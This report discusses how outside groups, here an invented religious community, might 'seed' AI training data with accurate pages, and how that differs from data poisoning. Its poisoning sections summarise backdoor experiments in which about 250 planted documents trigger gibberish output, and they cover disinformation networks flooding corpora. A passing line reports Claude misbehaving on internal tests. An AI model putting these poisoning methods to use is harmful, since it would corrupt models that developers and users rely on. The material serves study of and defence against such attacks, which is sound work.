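The community should also run the test on a model whose training data was collected before the pages were published. Any gap between the two halves would then come from chance or a mistake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check, comparing two samples of answers from the same model.

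One drawback of the test is that it keeps accurate pages offline for a year or more. The community would probably not want to hold back anything important, and the ending of the fast is already on its website. So it would have to use minor topics, and the result might not apply to subjects that many outsiders write about.

### Could the difference be due to chance?

Here are some invented results, with 100 questions in each half:

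| | Correct before | Correct after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published topics | 30% | 48% | +18 points |
| Unpublished topics | 31% | 40% | +9 points |

The estimated effect of publishing is 18 − 9 = 9 points. Half of the improvement on the published topics would have happened anyway.

Whether 9 points could be luck depends on how many individual answers changed. Suppose the new model gained 24 correct answers on the published topics and lost 6, and gained 15 and lost 6 on the others. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is

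standard error of a change = √(gained + lost − (gained − lost)² / n) / n

where n is the number of questions. This gives 5.2 points for the published half and 4.5 for the other. For the difference between them it is √(5.2² + 4.5²) ≈ 6.9 points. The 95% range is about two standard errors either side of the estimate, or from −4 to 22 points. Zero is well inside that range. If publishing had no effect at all, a gap of at least 9 points in one direction or the other would still turn up about one time in five.

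Even that is too optimistic, because the formula treats the 200 questions as independent. A model that did not learn from the page about a festival may get all five questions about it wrong. With a modest correlation of 0.2 between answers on the same topic, the standard error rises to about 9.2 points and the range widens to between −9 and 27. Such mistakes are common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40–60% too small. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, can correct for related answers.

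A community without a statistician could have a computer repeat the coin flips instead. For each pair of topics, the program randomly keeps or swaps the labels "published" and "unpublished", then recalculates the overall difference. It does this 10,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the simulated differences are at least as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. Because the program moves whole topics, it accounts for questions on the same topic being related.

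To have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 9 points, the community would need about 900 independent questions. With the correlation above, it would need about 1,600, or more than 300 topics with five questions each. Few small groups could manage that. With 40 topics, the test can reliably detect only an effect of about 26 points, so a result near zero would not show that the pages had failed. Adding topics improves the test more than adding questions about the same topics.

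Testing many models makes a false positive more likely. If publishing had no effect and the community tested ten models separately, there would be up to a 40% chance that at least one passed the 5% test by luck. The community should name the models it will count before it starts, and report the results for all of them.

### Scoring the framing

People have to judge the framing. The community could print each model's old and new answers side by side in random order, without dates or model names, and ask raters which describes the topic more fairly. The raters should not know which topics the community published data on, which rules out the volunteers who wrote the pages. Those volunteers might also recognise their own phrases.

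The raters should include members, who will notice a term that nobody in the community uses, and outsiders, who can say whether an answer is clear and whether it reads like an advertisement. Specific questions work better than a general fairness score. Raters can check whether the answer uses the community's own name for itself, whether it calls the community a sect, and how much of it is about the quarrel with the breakaway congregation.

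Two raters can agree often just by luck. Suppose they sort 100 answers into those that use the community's terms and those that use outsiders' terms, and agree on 80. If each of them put 70 answers in the second group, they would be expected to agree on 58 by chance (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58). A common measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

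A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.52, the instructions probably need work before the real scoring starts. If members and outsiders each agree among themselves but the two groups differ, clearer instructions may not help. The community should then report both sets of scores, because an average would hide the disagreement.

With an open model, the community could also adapt the paired answers that Brazilek and Dunn used for animal welfare. It could write pairs that state the same facts about a festival in nearly the same words but imply different judgements. It should drop any pair where the model already strongly prefers the community's version, since such a pair leaves little room for improvement.

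### Markers that show a text was used

The randomised test measures whether publishing changed the answers. A community may also want to know whether a developer trained on its text, and one way to find out is to put a marker in the text before releasing it.

The simplest marker is a random string of characters at the bottom of every page. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) describes how to test for one. The publisher picks the string at random from a huge number of possibilities, and later measures the model's loss (its prediction error) on that string and on many others that could have been picked. If the model never trained on the pages, its loss on the published string should be no lower, on average, than its loss on the others. If the loss is lower than for 99% of the alternatives, that is strong evidence that the model trained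 on the string.

Researchers also tried replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, a change readers can't see. This would be a bad choice for seeding, because a model splits the altered words into unusual tokens and might not connect the community's altered name with the normal spelling.

Other researchers have used repeated passages, invented facts and subtle patterns of word choice. The number of repetitions they needed varies widely:

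| Marker | Model and training data | Repetitions | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 176 billion parameters, 366 billion tokens | Reliable from about 90 | Token probabilities |
| Passage of 100 tokens | 1.3 billion parameters, 3 trillion tokens | 100 too few, 1,000 partly detectable | Token probabilities |
| Pattern of word choice | 1.7 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | One pass through the documents too few, 8–16 enough | Next-token predictions |
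| Invented fact | 160 million parameters, 100 million tokens | 256 documents | Token probabilities |
| Invented fact | 7 billion parameters, 100 million tokens of continued pretraining | 1,000 documents (the only number tried) | Ordinary questions |

The figure of 90 comes from strings that happened to be in BLOOM's training data, and some of the longest were detectable after only 12 appearances. The figure of 1,000 comes from *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024), for which Meeus, Shilov and colleagues hid passages in books. Given one passage from the training data and one the model had never seen, their test correctly identified the training passage about 75% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the result is weak evidence about any single book. Their smaller model and larger corpus probably explain why they needed so many more copies. Repeated passages make a page harder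 to read, and deduplication may remove them.

In *Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection*, Kirchenbauer, Bartoldson and colleagues (2026) created a pattern of word choice by having a model reword documents while favouring certain words according to a secret key. After a single pass, the marked documents made up about one part in 20,000 of the training text, and the test couldn't detect them. In the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, the community's whole collection would make up a share about a hundred times smaller. Some keys also gave high readings on models that had never trained on the marked text, so a publisher would need to test its key beforehand.

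Most of these tests need token probabilities or predictions for text that the publisher supplies, and closed models such as Claude don't provide them. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026), in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection*, avoid this problem by making small edits to the text so that randomly chosen pairs of words appear together more often, without changing the meaning. They then look for those pairs in 20,000 of the model's answers. The method detected this marker in 58 of 60 runs, but only after fine-tuning on the marked text. In pretraining, other data would dilute the marker far more.

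An invented fact is easier to check, because anyone can ask a model about it. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (Cui, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a made-up "Heritage Pie" from Argentina, filled with pheasant, okra and papaya. After training on 1,000 documents about the pie, and then on quiz questions, a model got the pie's details right 76.5% of the time. Cui and colleagues suggest hiding such text in web pages where only scrapers will find it, and argue that the text affects only people who take the data without permission.

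That defence doesn't work for a community that wants developers to use its text. If the marker succeeded, models would describe a festival that doesn't exist, and the community would have introduced the kind of error it set out to correct. A true detail that nobody has published before could also serve as a marker. If the founder's lamp came from one of fifty villages, a model that wasn't trained on the page has about a 2% chance of naming the right one. The unpublished half of the topics in the randomised test provides similar facts for comparison.

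### Searching open corpora

A community can search some corpora directly. The search engine that Xu and colleagues built finds exact text in 46 terabytes of data, including three Common Crawl archives from January to March 2025. It has a public web page, and because it matches raw characters, it should work in any language. Searching for a distinctive sentence from an older page would show whether those crawls included the page, but not whether a developer kept it after filtering. The indexes described in 2025 also can't contain anything published later.

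*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that starts from a model's answer instead. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeps the most unusual ones and shows the documents that contain them. It searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of an OLMo 2 model's training data in a few seconds. Its developers warn that a matching document did not necessarily cause the answer.

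In practice the matches can be useless. In *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, Willison (2025) asked the model for a short biography of himself. It got two of his jobs wrong, and the highlighted documents matched stock phrases such as "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the" but were unrelated to him.

A search for matching text can also miss a real effect, because a model can learn a fact from a page and state it in different words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on very short snippets but often failed to rank the true source first for longer ones, since each changed name broke the match. If the community has varied its wording, as it should, the lack of a match is only weak evidence that its pages had no effect.

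### What only developers can measure

The developer of a closed model can check which of the community's pages passed the filters and how many times the model trained on each. It can also train two small models, one with the pages and one without, and compare their answers. Attribution methods such as TrackStar and MAGIC require both the documents and the model's parameters, and MAGIC also requires a record of the training run.

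Outsiders can do some of this work when a developer releases everything. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes how two researchers estimated the influence of 5.68 million documents on Olmo 3's answers to several tests. They then made the model "unlearn" the literary texts that seemed most important for a test of social reasoning. The model's score on that test fell further than when it unlearned random texts from the same category. A researcher could do the same with the invented community's pages, and check whether the model's answers about the festivals get worse than they do after it unlearns other pages about religion.

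If a service reported how often each of the community's web addresses appeared in a closed model's final training data, the community could tell whether the developer had used its pages without needing access to the whole corpus. If it could get token probabilities for text it chose, it could test for a marker itself. To learn whether the pages changed the model's answers, it would still need the randomised test or an experiment by the developer.

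## How does seeding differ from poisoning?

In both seeding and poisoning, people outside an AI company try to change a model by putting text where the company will collect it. Crawlers and training programs process the invented community's glossary and a saboteur's page in the same way. Any difference has to lie in the text, the people who publish it or its effect on the model.

Official definitions don't settle whether seeding counts as poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines data poisoning as an attack in which "an adversary controls part of the training data". Its glossary has no entry for "adversary". A saboteur is clearly an adversary, but a critic of the community might call its volunteers adversaries too.

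OWASP's *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, guidance from a software security nonprofit, defines poisoning more broadly, to include manipulation of training data that introduces "vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases". Poisoning still ranks fifth on OWASP's 2026 list of the ten main risks, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. The word "biases" could cover some seeding. If the community gets a model to write "religion" where it used to write "sect", critics and members could disagree about whether the change introduced a bias or removed one.

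The result is a more useful way to tell seeding from poisoning. Poisoning makes a model behave in ways that its developer and users would reject. This definition clearly includes sabotage and excludes an accurate glossary, but many cases lie in between.

### What 250 documents can do

A well-known poisoning experiment initially seems encouraging for small publishers. For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and corpora of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added a small number of documents to plant a backdoor that would make a model produce gibberish whenever a particular string appeared in the prompt.

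With 250 of these documents, the backdoor worked in models of every size. With 100, it didn't. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, a share that shrank as the corpus grew:

| Parameters | Training tokens (about 20 per parameter) | Share from the 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 1 in 29,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 1 in 95,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 1 in 333,000 |
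| 13 billion | 260 billion | 1 in 619,000 |

In every case, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200. A rise of 50 is enough to mean noticeably garbled text. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a different backdoor, which made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. The number of planted documents mattered much more than their share of the text. This was also true when the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo, even with a hundred times as much ordinary data.

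The experiment is a limited guide to real attacks. Further training on ordinary text slowly weakened the language backdoor, and the researchers didn't test whether any backdoor planted in pretraining would survive realistic post-training. They also studied simple behaviours that are easy to measure, and more complex ones might need more documents.

### Why a tradition is not a trigger

The invented community's three million tokens are about seven times as many as the 250 documents contained, but that does not mean the community has more than enough.

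A trigger appears only in the planted documents, so the model learns about it from no other text. Vassilev and colleagues say a trigger must be rare so that users don't notice anything wrong. Rarity also helps in training, for the same reason that a unique signal helps a small group influence a classifier. A tradition, by contrast, is usually described in other texts, which compete with what the community publishes.

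The planted documents also all teach the model the same simple response, gibberish, to the same string. The community's text covers hundreds of facts, and only a few sentences may say how the fast ends. People will ask about this in many different ways, and the model needs specific information to answer correctly, which it doesn't need to produce gibberish.

Teaching a model a false claim seems to take more text than planting a trigger. In experiments by Slocum and colleagues, a model typically needed 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one million to five million tokens, before it treated a false claim as true. Implausible claims needed more. The results aren't directly comparable, because Slocum and colleagues continued training a finished model and used stricter tests. But the claims made up a far larger share of the added text than 250 documents would in pretraining, which should have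 made them easier to learn.

The near-constant number also conflicts less with a threshold frequency than it appears to. In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, the corpus grew in proportion to the model. If the exponent that Gu and colleagues measured held over that range of sizes, the number of documents needed would fall from 250 for the smallest model to about 160 for the largest. Souly and colleagues tried only 100, 250 and 500, so they could easily have missed a change of that size. However, they also varied the amount of text fourfold for their two smaller models and saw little difference, which the threshold formula doesn't predict.

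The name of an almost unknown tradition may be more like a poisoning trigger than a famous tradition's name is. If nobody else uses the name, nearly everything a model learns about it comes from the community. A few hundred consistent documents might then be enough to teach the model a simple association, such as between the name and the word "religion".

On the other hand, there was no competing text about the people Gu and colleagues invented either, and small models still failed to learn about them after thousands of exposures. A model trained on many descriptions of better-known religions' fasts may also describe this community's fast as ending at sunset, even if no page about the community includes that detail. The existing experiments don't show which of these comparisons is closer. Researchers could test this by training models on a few hundred documents about an invented religion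 and varying how much text about it appears in the rest of the corpus.

### A false story about real fires

Backdoors are a special case. A community is more likely to face an ordinary false story that outsiders repeat, with no trigger at all.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, studied Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires that said police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters and had charged only 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

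The researchers trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on 100 passages from the misleading posts, on corrected versions of the same passages, or on unrelated text. They did this three times for each and then asked every copy 12 questions, such as requests for a summary of the fires or a public briefing:

| Training text | Answers that asserted arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
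| Unrelated text | 1 of 36 |

Ten of the 12 questions didn't mention arson, yet they produced 13 of the 15 assertions. Requests for a public briefing were the most affected. The models often repeated the story without the inflated number. They also claimed that people had been arrested for arson after training on text that kept the misleading wording but gave the figure of 24.

The passages made up 1.76% of a short training run, a far larger share than a few Facebook posts would have in a real corpus. The experiment shows what can happen once a model has learned a story, but not how easily a model would learn one.

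Tian and Rizoiu also tested false statements that did have plenty of competing text, such as "The capital of France is Berlin". They trained eight models on 1,000 false statements for each country. In direct tests, the models preferred the false capital 96–100% of the time. When the researchers then used the models' yes-or-no answers to pick a capital from eight cities, the result was the false capital only 2–14 percentage points more often than with models trained on true statements. The models had probably kept much of what they had learned earlier about Paris.

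Later training on the true facts corrected the direct answers but not the choices that depended on them. A community that gets a false claim corrected should therefore test a model with indirect requests, such as for a travel guide or a lesson plan, as well as direct questions, to see whether the false claim reappears.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that translate and republish material from Russian state media and similar sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), the report on a multilingual model, says the network produced more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to reach training data rather than human readers. This tactic is known as LLM grooming.

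In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated a Russian disinformation network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributes this to training in its headline, but the NewsGuard statement in the article refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", which suggests that the claims came from search instead.

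Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, offer another explanation: data voids, which are subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search turns up mostly poor ones. The researchers put 13 questions based on Russian disinformation to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% linked to a Pravda site, often with a warning. The links appeared in answers to very specific questions about details that mainstream news hadn't covered, and never in answers about widely debunked claims. The researchers also say that NewsGuard did not publish all its questions, and that it counted some answers that had identified a claim as disinformation.

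The researchers conclude that gaps in reliable information explain their results better than grooming does. Their evidence is consistent with that conclusion, but also with successful grooming. Planted text should have the most effect where little else exists, so under either explanation chatbots would have trouble with obscure questions. The chatbots could also search the web, so the test could not isolate what they had learned in training. Both may be happening. Lawfare, a website about law and national security, describes false stories that exploit data voids alongside deliberate attempts to corrupt AI systems.

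The most direct evidence about training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an investigation by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank. Common Crawl held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B had memorised such material by giving it the opening of an article and checking whether it could continue word for word. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most of the Pravda articles existed, so DFRLab could only test older material.

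The model reproduced almost all of a 2023 article from RT, a Russian state broadcaster, which Common Crawl had saved at least 17 times, but DFRLab could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian operation that had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive. Many pages from a pro-Chinese network were empty in the archive because they load their text with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run. A community should check that its own website doesn't have the same problem.

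DFRLab writes that training data "has already been compromised". Its evidence shows that the pages are in an archive and that one model memorised an RT article, but not that either changed how a model answers ordinary questions. It also cites the 250-document result as a threat to models' answers in general, although those documents affected only what a model wrote after the trigger. Whether the Pravda network has influenced any model through training is still unknown. There is better evidence that it influences models' answers through search, mainly on subjects that few others cover.

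A small community's history may be a data void, which a hostile website could fill as easily as an accurate one.

### Truth and selection

The simplest distinction is that seeding spreads accurate text, while poisoning spreads falsehoods. For a religion, accuracy has to mean describing the tradition correctly. Outsiders may not believe that the community's founder spoke with angels, but the community can truthfully write in its archive that members believe it.

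Training does not check which statements are true. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, a 2026 study of very small models, reports that models tend to prefer correct answers when their training data contains contradictory answers. Its 86-million-parameter model preferred the correct answer to random errors 59% of the time, and smaller models did no better than chance. Errors that are consistent with one another may be harder to reject, and a coordinated campaign can supply many such errors.

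Checking whether content is true also fails to identify some poisoning. The gibberish in Souly and colleagues' experiment was neither true nor false. True statements can mislead when they are selected to support one side, as Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) showed for retrieval in *Factual Yet One-Sided*. For 210 controversial questions, they added factually correct documents that argued for only one side. When these made up about 19% of the documents on a topic, the answers of all four models they tested moved towards that side, and adding more documents increased the shift. The researchers call this "stance poisoning".

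By that standard, almost any community archive could look like poisoning, because it will describe the lamp and the meal afterwards at length but may contain little about the quarrel that led to the breakaway congregation.

The usual reply is that everyone who publishes chooses what to include. Museums, newspapers and critics who write memoirs leave things out too, and nobody expects a religious community to argue its opponents' case. Readers can allow for these omissions because they know whose website they are on.

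That reply is weaker for training than for reading. A model may learn the community's version without learning whose version it is, and its users will then see a one-sided account presented as general knowledge. The problem is worst where the community is almost the only source, which is also where seeding is likely to work best. The community can say that the split happened, state what the two sides disagree about, and attribute its own view with phrases such as "Members believe that...", without having to publish its critics' arguments. This at least puts the attribution in the training data, though a model may still not learn it.

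Yang and colleagues' remedy is to give a model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one. This brought answers closer to balance in all eight of their main tests, but it suits debates with two recognisable sides. The question of how a fast ends has no opposing side. On whether the community is a cult, a fixed quota would give critics equal space regardless of the quality of their evidence.

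### Authorship and intent

In several cases, seeding and poisoning differ in whether the source is open about its authorship, not in whether the content is true. The community puts its name on every page of its archive. A government that sends scripts to newspapers hides its part in the articles, and attackers who plant backdoors don't put their names on them.

Openness mostly helps people who see the original page. Models usually train on text without its web address, and wording spreads to other sites, as Waight and colleagues found with the Chinese scripts. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, found a similar problem in search results. Trained coders labeled 2,183 results in nine languages, and a blocklist of known propaganda outlets missed most of the results that supported Russian propaganda narratives, because mainstream sites carried such content too. Still, a developer,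 a journalist or a rival group can find out who is behind a claim much more easily when the page is signed than when it is anonymous.

The intention to change a model is a poor test for poisoning, even though intent seems more basic than truth or openness. It would place BDRC closer to poisoning than China's Publicity Department. BDRC openly hopes that AI systems will train on its Tibetan texts, which few people would call an attack. The Publicity Department wrote its scripts for newspaper readers, and Waight and colleagues believe that the effect on models has so far been unintentional. They compare the mechanism to data poisoning but add that it doesn't require intent.

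An intention to deceive is a better test, but outsiders have to infer it. According to Resilience Media, a report by the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, lists LLM grooming as only one of three main motives even for the Pravda network. Another is to saturate the internet with the network's content. A volunteer who publishes an exaggerated history of the community may sincerely believe it.

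### Readers, volume and side effects

Another possible test is whether anyone would want to read the text. Probably nobody would want to read the fiftieth machine-written paraphrase of a paragraph about how the fast ends, but the community's glossary and festival calendar each have their own readers, even though both may repeat that information.

This test catches most spam but misses scripted news, which has millions of readers. It would also be unfair to some honest projects. Few people read a Hugging Face dataset in full, and a file of matched sentences in two languages may be useful only to software. When a publisher labels a dataset as a dataset, developers know what they are getting. Pages with no real audience are more suspicious when the publisher disguises them as an ordinary blog or news site.

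Volume doesn't reliably distinguish seeding from poisoning, because poisoning can involve very little text and an honest archive such as BDRC's can be huge. It matters more whether the volume gives a false impression of how many people agree. In the Chinese data that Waight and colleagues examined, documents that matched state-coordinated media were about 41 times as numerous as pages from the Chinese Wikipedia, and much of that apparent agreement came from a single source. One member who runs twenty websites about the fast would also create a false impression of agreement, while twenty members who write about it from experience would not.

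Finally, poisoning might be detectable through damage to unrelated behaviour, but the evidence is mixed. After Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on false capitals, its score on a broad knowledge test fell by 4.4 points. Training on true capitals lowered the score almost as much, and the 0.3-point difference could easily be chance. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), by contrast, states in its full title that training models against their own beliefs can induce misalignment, which would mean that some false text does wider harm.

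Side effects are therefore a reason to worry about falsehoods, but their absence does little to show whether a model was poisoned. A well-made backdoor leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged, because other changes might reveal it. Brazilek and colleagues measured an influence from the animal-welfare edits that was also confined to its subject, and those edits were accurate and followed Wikipedia's policies.

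### Five cases

The table applies the six tests to five cases. The paraphrase sites are a hypothetical case in which a volunteer uses an AI model to reword the community's history for hundreds of websites that appear to have different owners.

| | Sourced archive | Coordinated true edits | Paraphrase sites | State-scripted news | Hidden trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate? | Yes | Yes, but selective | Mostly | Varies | Doesn't apply |
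| Open about authorship? | Yes | Partly | No | No | No |
| Intended to change models? | Partly or wholly | Possibly | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Written for readers? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Volume | Any | Small | Large | Very large | Small |
| Effects on unrelated behaviour? | None expected | None found | Unknown | Unknown | None without the trigger |

The archive is seeding and the hidden trigger is poisoning under any definition. No single row of the table is enough to classify the other three cases correctly.

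Coordinated true edits to Wikipedia are closer to publishing an archive than to poisoning. Their weakness is that a few volunteers choose what to emphasize and can make one issue prominent in a hundred articles. But Wikipedia records each change, and other editors can shorten or remove a passage that gets too much space. A campaign that hid its coordination, or worked on articles that nobody else watched, would be harder to defend.

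State-scripted news is closer to poisoning in its effect, though calling it that stretches a word that normally implies an attack on the model. Even if nobody aimed the news at a model, the resulting answers are no more reliable, and users who ask about a government would probably object if they knew that the government had written much of the text behind the answer.

The paraphrase sites matter most for a small community, because they are cheap and could work. Every page might be accurate, and the volunteer might only want to correct an old prejudice. But the sites are deceptive because they appear to have hundreds of owners, which makes one account look like widespread agreement. The tactic could also backfire if a journalist or developer noticed the pattern and began to distrust the community's real website.

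The volunteer could publish the same paraphrases on the community's own site, in a dataset labelled as machine-written, with a link to the original history. A developer could then decide whether to use all of the paraphrases, some of them or only the original.

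## What should developers permit?

Suppose a developer's crawl contains both the community's labelled dataset and several hundred anonymous sites that paraphrase the same history. The developer has to decide whether to train on either, and published data policies offer little guidance. Developers who document their data mostly select it by permission, quality and duplication. The Apertus team drops sites that block AI crawlers, the Common Pile leaves out works with non-commercial licences, and the Olmo 3 team scores pages for quality. These rules apply regardless of who wrote a page or why, so seeded text is filtered in the same way as any other text.

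### Filtering out a viewpoint

*TildeOpen LLM* documents an exception. Tilde, a Latvian company, trained this 30-billion-parameter model on 34 European languages and wanted to keep Russian state propaganda out of it. The developers first removed pages from blacklisted websites, drawing on work by bodies such as Latvia's media regulator. They still found propaganda in the remaining text, so they sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups based on which words often occur together. They then deleted the groups whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT matters, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

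The blacklist excluded certain publishers, while the topic filter excluded documents on certain subjects, whoever wrote them. An exiled Russian journalist's article about the war or a gay Russian's memoir could easily have been grouped with the propaganda. The description of the filter includes no estimate of how many deleted documents were propaganda.

Tilde had a serious reason for the filter and published what it did, so critics can object. But the method would be a poor way to handle small religions. A developer who used it to keep out recruitment material from new religious movements could also delete those movements' own archives, former members' accounts and the scholarship.

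### Asking religious leaders

Several AI companies have sought advice from religious leaders. In spring 2026, representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies attended the first "Faith-AI Covenant" roundtable in New York. CP24's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) names the organiser as the Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities, a Geneva-based group that also works on extremism and human trafficking. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tech is turning increasingly to religion* (2026) reports that advocates of AI regulation and safety are sceptical.

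Anthropic and OpenAI state different aims for their models. Fauria (2026), in *To make AI morally good, tech companies are turning to religion*, quotes Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who told an audience at the Vatican, "These are not questions a lab can answer." Sam Altman wants ChatGPT to reflect the "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* rejects aligning its models with any one tradition and says Claude should draw on religious, secular and political viewpoints "with equal depth and rigor". A community of twenty thousand people would do much better under equal depth than under a weighted average. But equal depth is also harder to deliver, because a model can't go into much depth about a tradition it barely encountered in training.

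So far the consultations have mostly been about how AI should behave. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, told Fauria that Anthropic explained its models at her meeting and the guests then responded. The questions ranged from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use a chatbot for literacy lessons. Neither Sullivan's account nor Anthropic's mentions choosing which texts about a religion to train on.

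The talks can still lead to changes in a model. After a session with scholars of neuroscience and character, Anthropic gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments in the middle of a task. Claude misbehaved much less often on several internal tests, though the company doesn't yet know whether the reminder or just the pause helped. Anthropic says the conversations might also affect Claude's constitution (the document that sets out its values), its training and the behaviours the company tests. A community could reasonably ask Anthropic to test how Claude describes small faiths.

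### Existing rules for similar problems

For two decades, Wikipedia has dealt with contributors who have a stake in what they write about. Under its conflict of interest guideline, any outside relationship, including a religious one, can create a conflict. Editors with a conflict should disclose it and propose changes on the article's discussion page instead of making them directly. People who write on behalf of a subject's opponents can also have a conflict, so the guideline could apply to both a community elder and a former member who campaigns against the elders.

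The guideline also advises volunteers who review proposed changes to search for independent sources themselves and to look out for "unnecessary detail that may have been added to overwhelm something negative". A developer could apply the same check to an archive with a thousand pages on ritual and one sentence on why people left.

Wikipedia's guideline on canvassing accepts open, neutral invitations to join a discussion and discourages invitations that are secret, slanted, or sent only to likely supporters. By analogy, the community may ask its members to write about the fast, but it should not tell them what to conclude or ask only those who will praise the fast.

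Wikipedia editors began fighting in 2005 over whether to call the Church of Scientology a cult or a religion. In 2009, administrators presented evidence that people were using multiple accounts on the church's computers to promote it. That May, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, a panel of elected volunteers, blocked the church's network addresses, and it didn't lift the block until 2022. The committee also banned many of the church's critics because it found both sides had abused the rules. The church denied running an organised campaign.

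Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee could judge how people had behaved without having to decide whether Scientology was a cult, because Wikipedia records every edit. A web crawl contains no such record, so a developer would find it much harder to do the same.

Google defines spam as techniques that deceive users or manipulate its search systems, and the definition now includes attempts to manipulate AI answers in Search. The earlier wording, which Search Engine Land prints beside the new one, mentioned only ranking. According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*, the change dates from May 15, 2026 and extends existing rules to AI answers without adding new ones.

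One of those rules closely fits the paraphrase sites. Google prohibits producing many unoriginal pages mainly to manipulate rankings when they offer users little or no value. Its examples include automated rewording and using several sites to hide the scale. Google may rank such sites lower or remove them from its results, so the community could lose visibility in search if a volunteer tried this. A useful translation of the scriptures should be safe, since the rule depends on purpose and value to readers. These policies cover Google Search, not the data Google uses to train Gemini.

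The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content used to train them. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, companies list the main public datasets they used and, if they crawled the web themselves, the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then.

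The community's website might well qualify for a large company's list, since Zuckerman's much smaller blog was in the top 1% of the roughly 15 million sites in C4. But it probably wouldn't make a list of only 1,000 sites, and a company that got the pages from Common Crawl might have to name only that archive. The community also couldn't learn from the summary how much weight its pages had or whether they changed any answers.

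### Six options and one dispute

To compare what developers could do, suppose the invented community's archive has 1,200 pages, including a history in which the community says that families stay in touch with anyone who leaves. Fifteen former members run a 60-page website where they say that elders told their relatives to stop speaking to them. Journalists and scholars have written another 40 pages. The practice may have differed between congregations, so both accounts may be honest.

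| Option | Closest existing practice |
|---|---|
| Treat all public text alike | Ordinary data selection, within filters for permission, quality and copies |
| Admit seeded text only if its publisher discloses who wrote it | Wikipedia's disclosure rule |
| Cap the weight of any coordinated source | Deduplication, which catches copies but misses thorough rewording |
| Open a deposit channel for community collections | Public dataset sites such as Hugging Face |
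| Correct portrayals in post-training with community reviewers | Consultations about models' values |
| Rely on retrieval and cite the community's own pages | Web search in assistants |

Developers already use the first and last options. The other four are proposals, and the judgements about how they would work are this report's own inferences.

A company that treats all text alike doesn't have to judge publishers' motives or decide which groups deserve to be heard. AI companies have no special skill at either, and few believers would want a company to have the power to choose which religions' accounts of themselves to approve. Projects such as BDRC's also depend on developers using public text without asking why someone published it.

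But applying the same rule to every page gives more influence to whoever publishes more. In the dispute, a model could train on 20 pages from the community for each page from the former members. That ratio reflects which side had more volunteers and isn't evidence of whether elders told families to cut people off. The rule also rewards cheating, since a side can get more text into the corpus by setting up paraphrase sites.

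**Requiring disclosed authorship** would burden an honest archive very little, and it would give developers a reason to reject the paraphrase sites. Its main weakness is that developers can't easily recognise seeded text when the publisher doesn't disclose it, so a less candid publisher could avoid a condition that BDRC, which is open about its aims, would have to meet.

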